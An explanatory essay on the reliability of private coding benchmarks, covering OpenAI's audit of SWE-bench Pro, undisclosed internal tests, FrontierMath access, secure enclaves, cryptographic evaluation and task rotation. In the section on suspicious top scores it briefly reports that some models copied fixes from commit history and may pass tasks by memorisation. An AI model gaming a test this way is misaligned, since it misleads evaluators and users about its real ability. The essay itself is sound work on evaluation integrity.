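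Private tasks can't get the public scrutiny that exposed serious faults in SWE-bench Pro. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter compared each task's instructions and tests with models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, AI agents with access to each task's repository and test environment ran the tests and examined why models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In all, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, were judged broken.

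In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each of the 286 tasks. They formed their own opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its February recommendation that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro.

The audit found four kinds of fault. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Some instructions left out behaviour that the tests checked, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults make a model look worse than it is. The fourth fault, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents identified it as the main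 fault in 4.1%.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so it may have missed some broken ones. The engineers knew that every task they received was already suspected of being broken, which may have made them more likely to find fault. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases.

The audit also makes the highest scores look suspicious. A score of 80.3%, the highest that OpenAI cites, means a model passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. Tests that check too little can account for roughly 30 of those passes in the first case and 69 in the second. The other 26 or 36 would have to come from tasks with unfair tests or instructions, which a model might pass by memorisation, by finding the fix during the test or by a good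 guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the commit history.

OpenAI could do all this only because the tasks, tests and gold patches were public. Scale built the 276 commercial tasks with much the same process. If 30% of those are also broken, about 83 give unreliable results, but outsiders can't check because Scale can't release the code for legal reasons. Outside criticism also improved the public tasks, and Scale published the repaired V2 set about eleven weeks after the audit.

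Other researchers can only partly check OpenAI's audit. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Researchers therefore can't compare the tasks OpenAI judged broken with those Scale repaired, or recalculate old scores without the broken tasks.

Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the test's composition or vetting and gave no results for other companies' models. Without knowing the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain could be due to chance. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points with 100 tasks and 2.0 points with 1,000.

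A company with a stake in the results may also have access to a benchmark that the public can't see. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to rely on what the two organisations said about it.

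Meta's stake in Scale raises a similar concern about whether the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro is kept from Meta's model developers. The stake does not give them access to the tasks, but readers have to trust Scale to keep the tasks private.

### Contracts and secure hardware

The easiest way to protect a private benchmark is to have the model provider agree not to store the data. Evaluators may have to give up features such as batch processing, and may need special approval for the newest models. The agreement covers only whether the provider stores the code it receives, so it doesn't prevent former staff from leaking the code, the code from being sold again, or developers from selecting models by their benchmark scores. Evaluators also have to trust the provider to keep the agreement.

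Secure hardware replaces some of that trust with technical checks. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside. The model's owner and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they expect. If it does, the owner uploads the encrypted model and the evaluator uploads the encrypted tasks. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results both sides agreed to share, and shuts down.

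Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The auditing institute AVERI encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. According to the paper, this was the first time that one organisation's proprietary model had been tested on another's closed benchmark without either side revealing its material. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

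However, the trial still required AVERI to trust Google heavily. The design normally limits either side's hidden code to operations that can't send data out. Google's team found it too difficult to rebuild Gemini's software that way, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The method's basic guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Using another company's cloud would remove that last conflict, though the model's owner might be less willing to put its weights there.

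The hardware adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. Coding benchmarks would also be harder to run this way than a set of text prompts. An agent issues commands over dozens of steps, so the repository and its test environment would have to run inside the protected system too. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need a protected cluster of many machines.

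Cryptography can reduce the reliance on chip makers. *TRUCE* (Rajore and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for private benchmarking that supports both secure hardware and secure multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. In the simplest form, one party splits a secret number x into a random number s and the remainder x − s, and gives the other party one piece. Neither piece reveals x on its own. The parties can add secret numbers by adding their own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so this method is far slower than ordinary computing. Rajore and colleagues found the overhead negligible with secure hardware and "tractable" with cryptography, but a coding agent that reads thousands of lines of code would be very demanding.

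Neither method would have prevented the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. Even when an enclave proves which tests it ran, those tests may be unfair.

### Rotation, delayed release and audits

Evaluators can limit the damage from a leak by replacing the tasks regularly. Retiring a whole codebase is safer than retiring a single task, because agents read many files besides the ones they edit. At Turing's prices, 18 modern codebases would cost at most $180,000, though exclusive rights would presumably cost more. Preparing the tasks is probably the larger expense, because engineers must build each environment, write the requirements and check the tests. Scores on old and new sets are also hard to compare, as with the monthly tasks in SWE-rebench.

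*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating access logs, handling rules and usage history as part of the measurement, because a private set's exposure changes over time. An evaluator could record which providers received each codebase, on what date and under which retention terms. If a provider later reported a leak, the evaluator could exclude the affected tasks from the scores of models trained after that date.

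Publishing retired tasks would let outsiders check them but would make them unusable in future tests. This works well for newly written problems, and the K Prize comes close to it by fixing the entries before it collects the tasks. It works less well for company code, because the owner may still be using the code or may have sold it on the condition that it stays private. Labelbox, for instance, promises founders no public reuse of their code. A benchmark maker wanting to publish later would have to buy that right at the start, and would probably pay more for it.

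An independent auditor can examine the tasks without publishing them, and can estimate how many are broken from a random sample. If it drew 60 of the 276 commercial tasks and found faults in 18, it would estimate that 30% are broken, with a standard error of about 5 points. With five engineers reviewing each task, this would take 300 reviews, compared with 1,430 in OpenAI's audit. The benchmark maker would have to let the auditor choose the sample and publish the result, whatever it was. Each extra reviewer is another person who has seen the answers.

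Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish scores only with an audit trail, and would also apply this rule to companies' internal benchmarks. The trail would cover how reviewers checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leakage, and how uncertain the scores are. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a separate score for that part.

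Private benchmarks could meet most of these demands without revealing any code. Unstated requirements are the main difficulty, because listing the exact function names that the tests expect would reveal part of the answer. The benchmark's makers could still report how many tasks have unstated requirements and how many unpublished runs each developer received. Readers would have to trust these reports unless an auditor confirmed them. Scale could begin by publishing the missing turn limits for its commercial scores on SWE-bench Pro.
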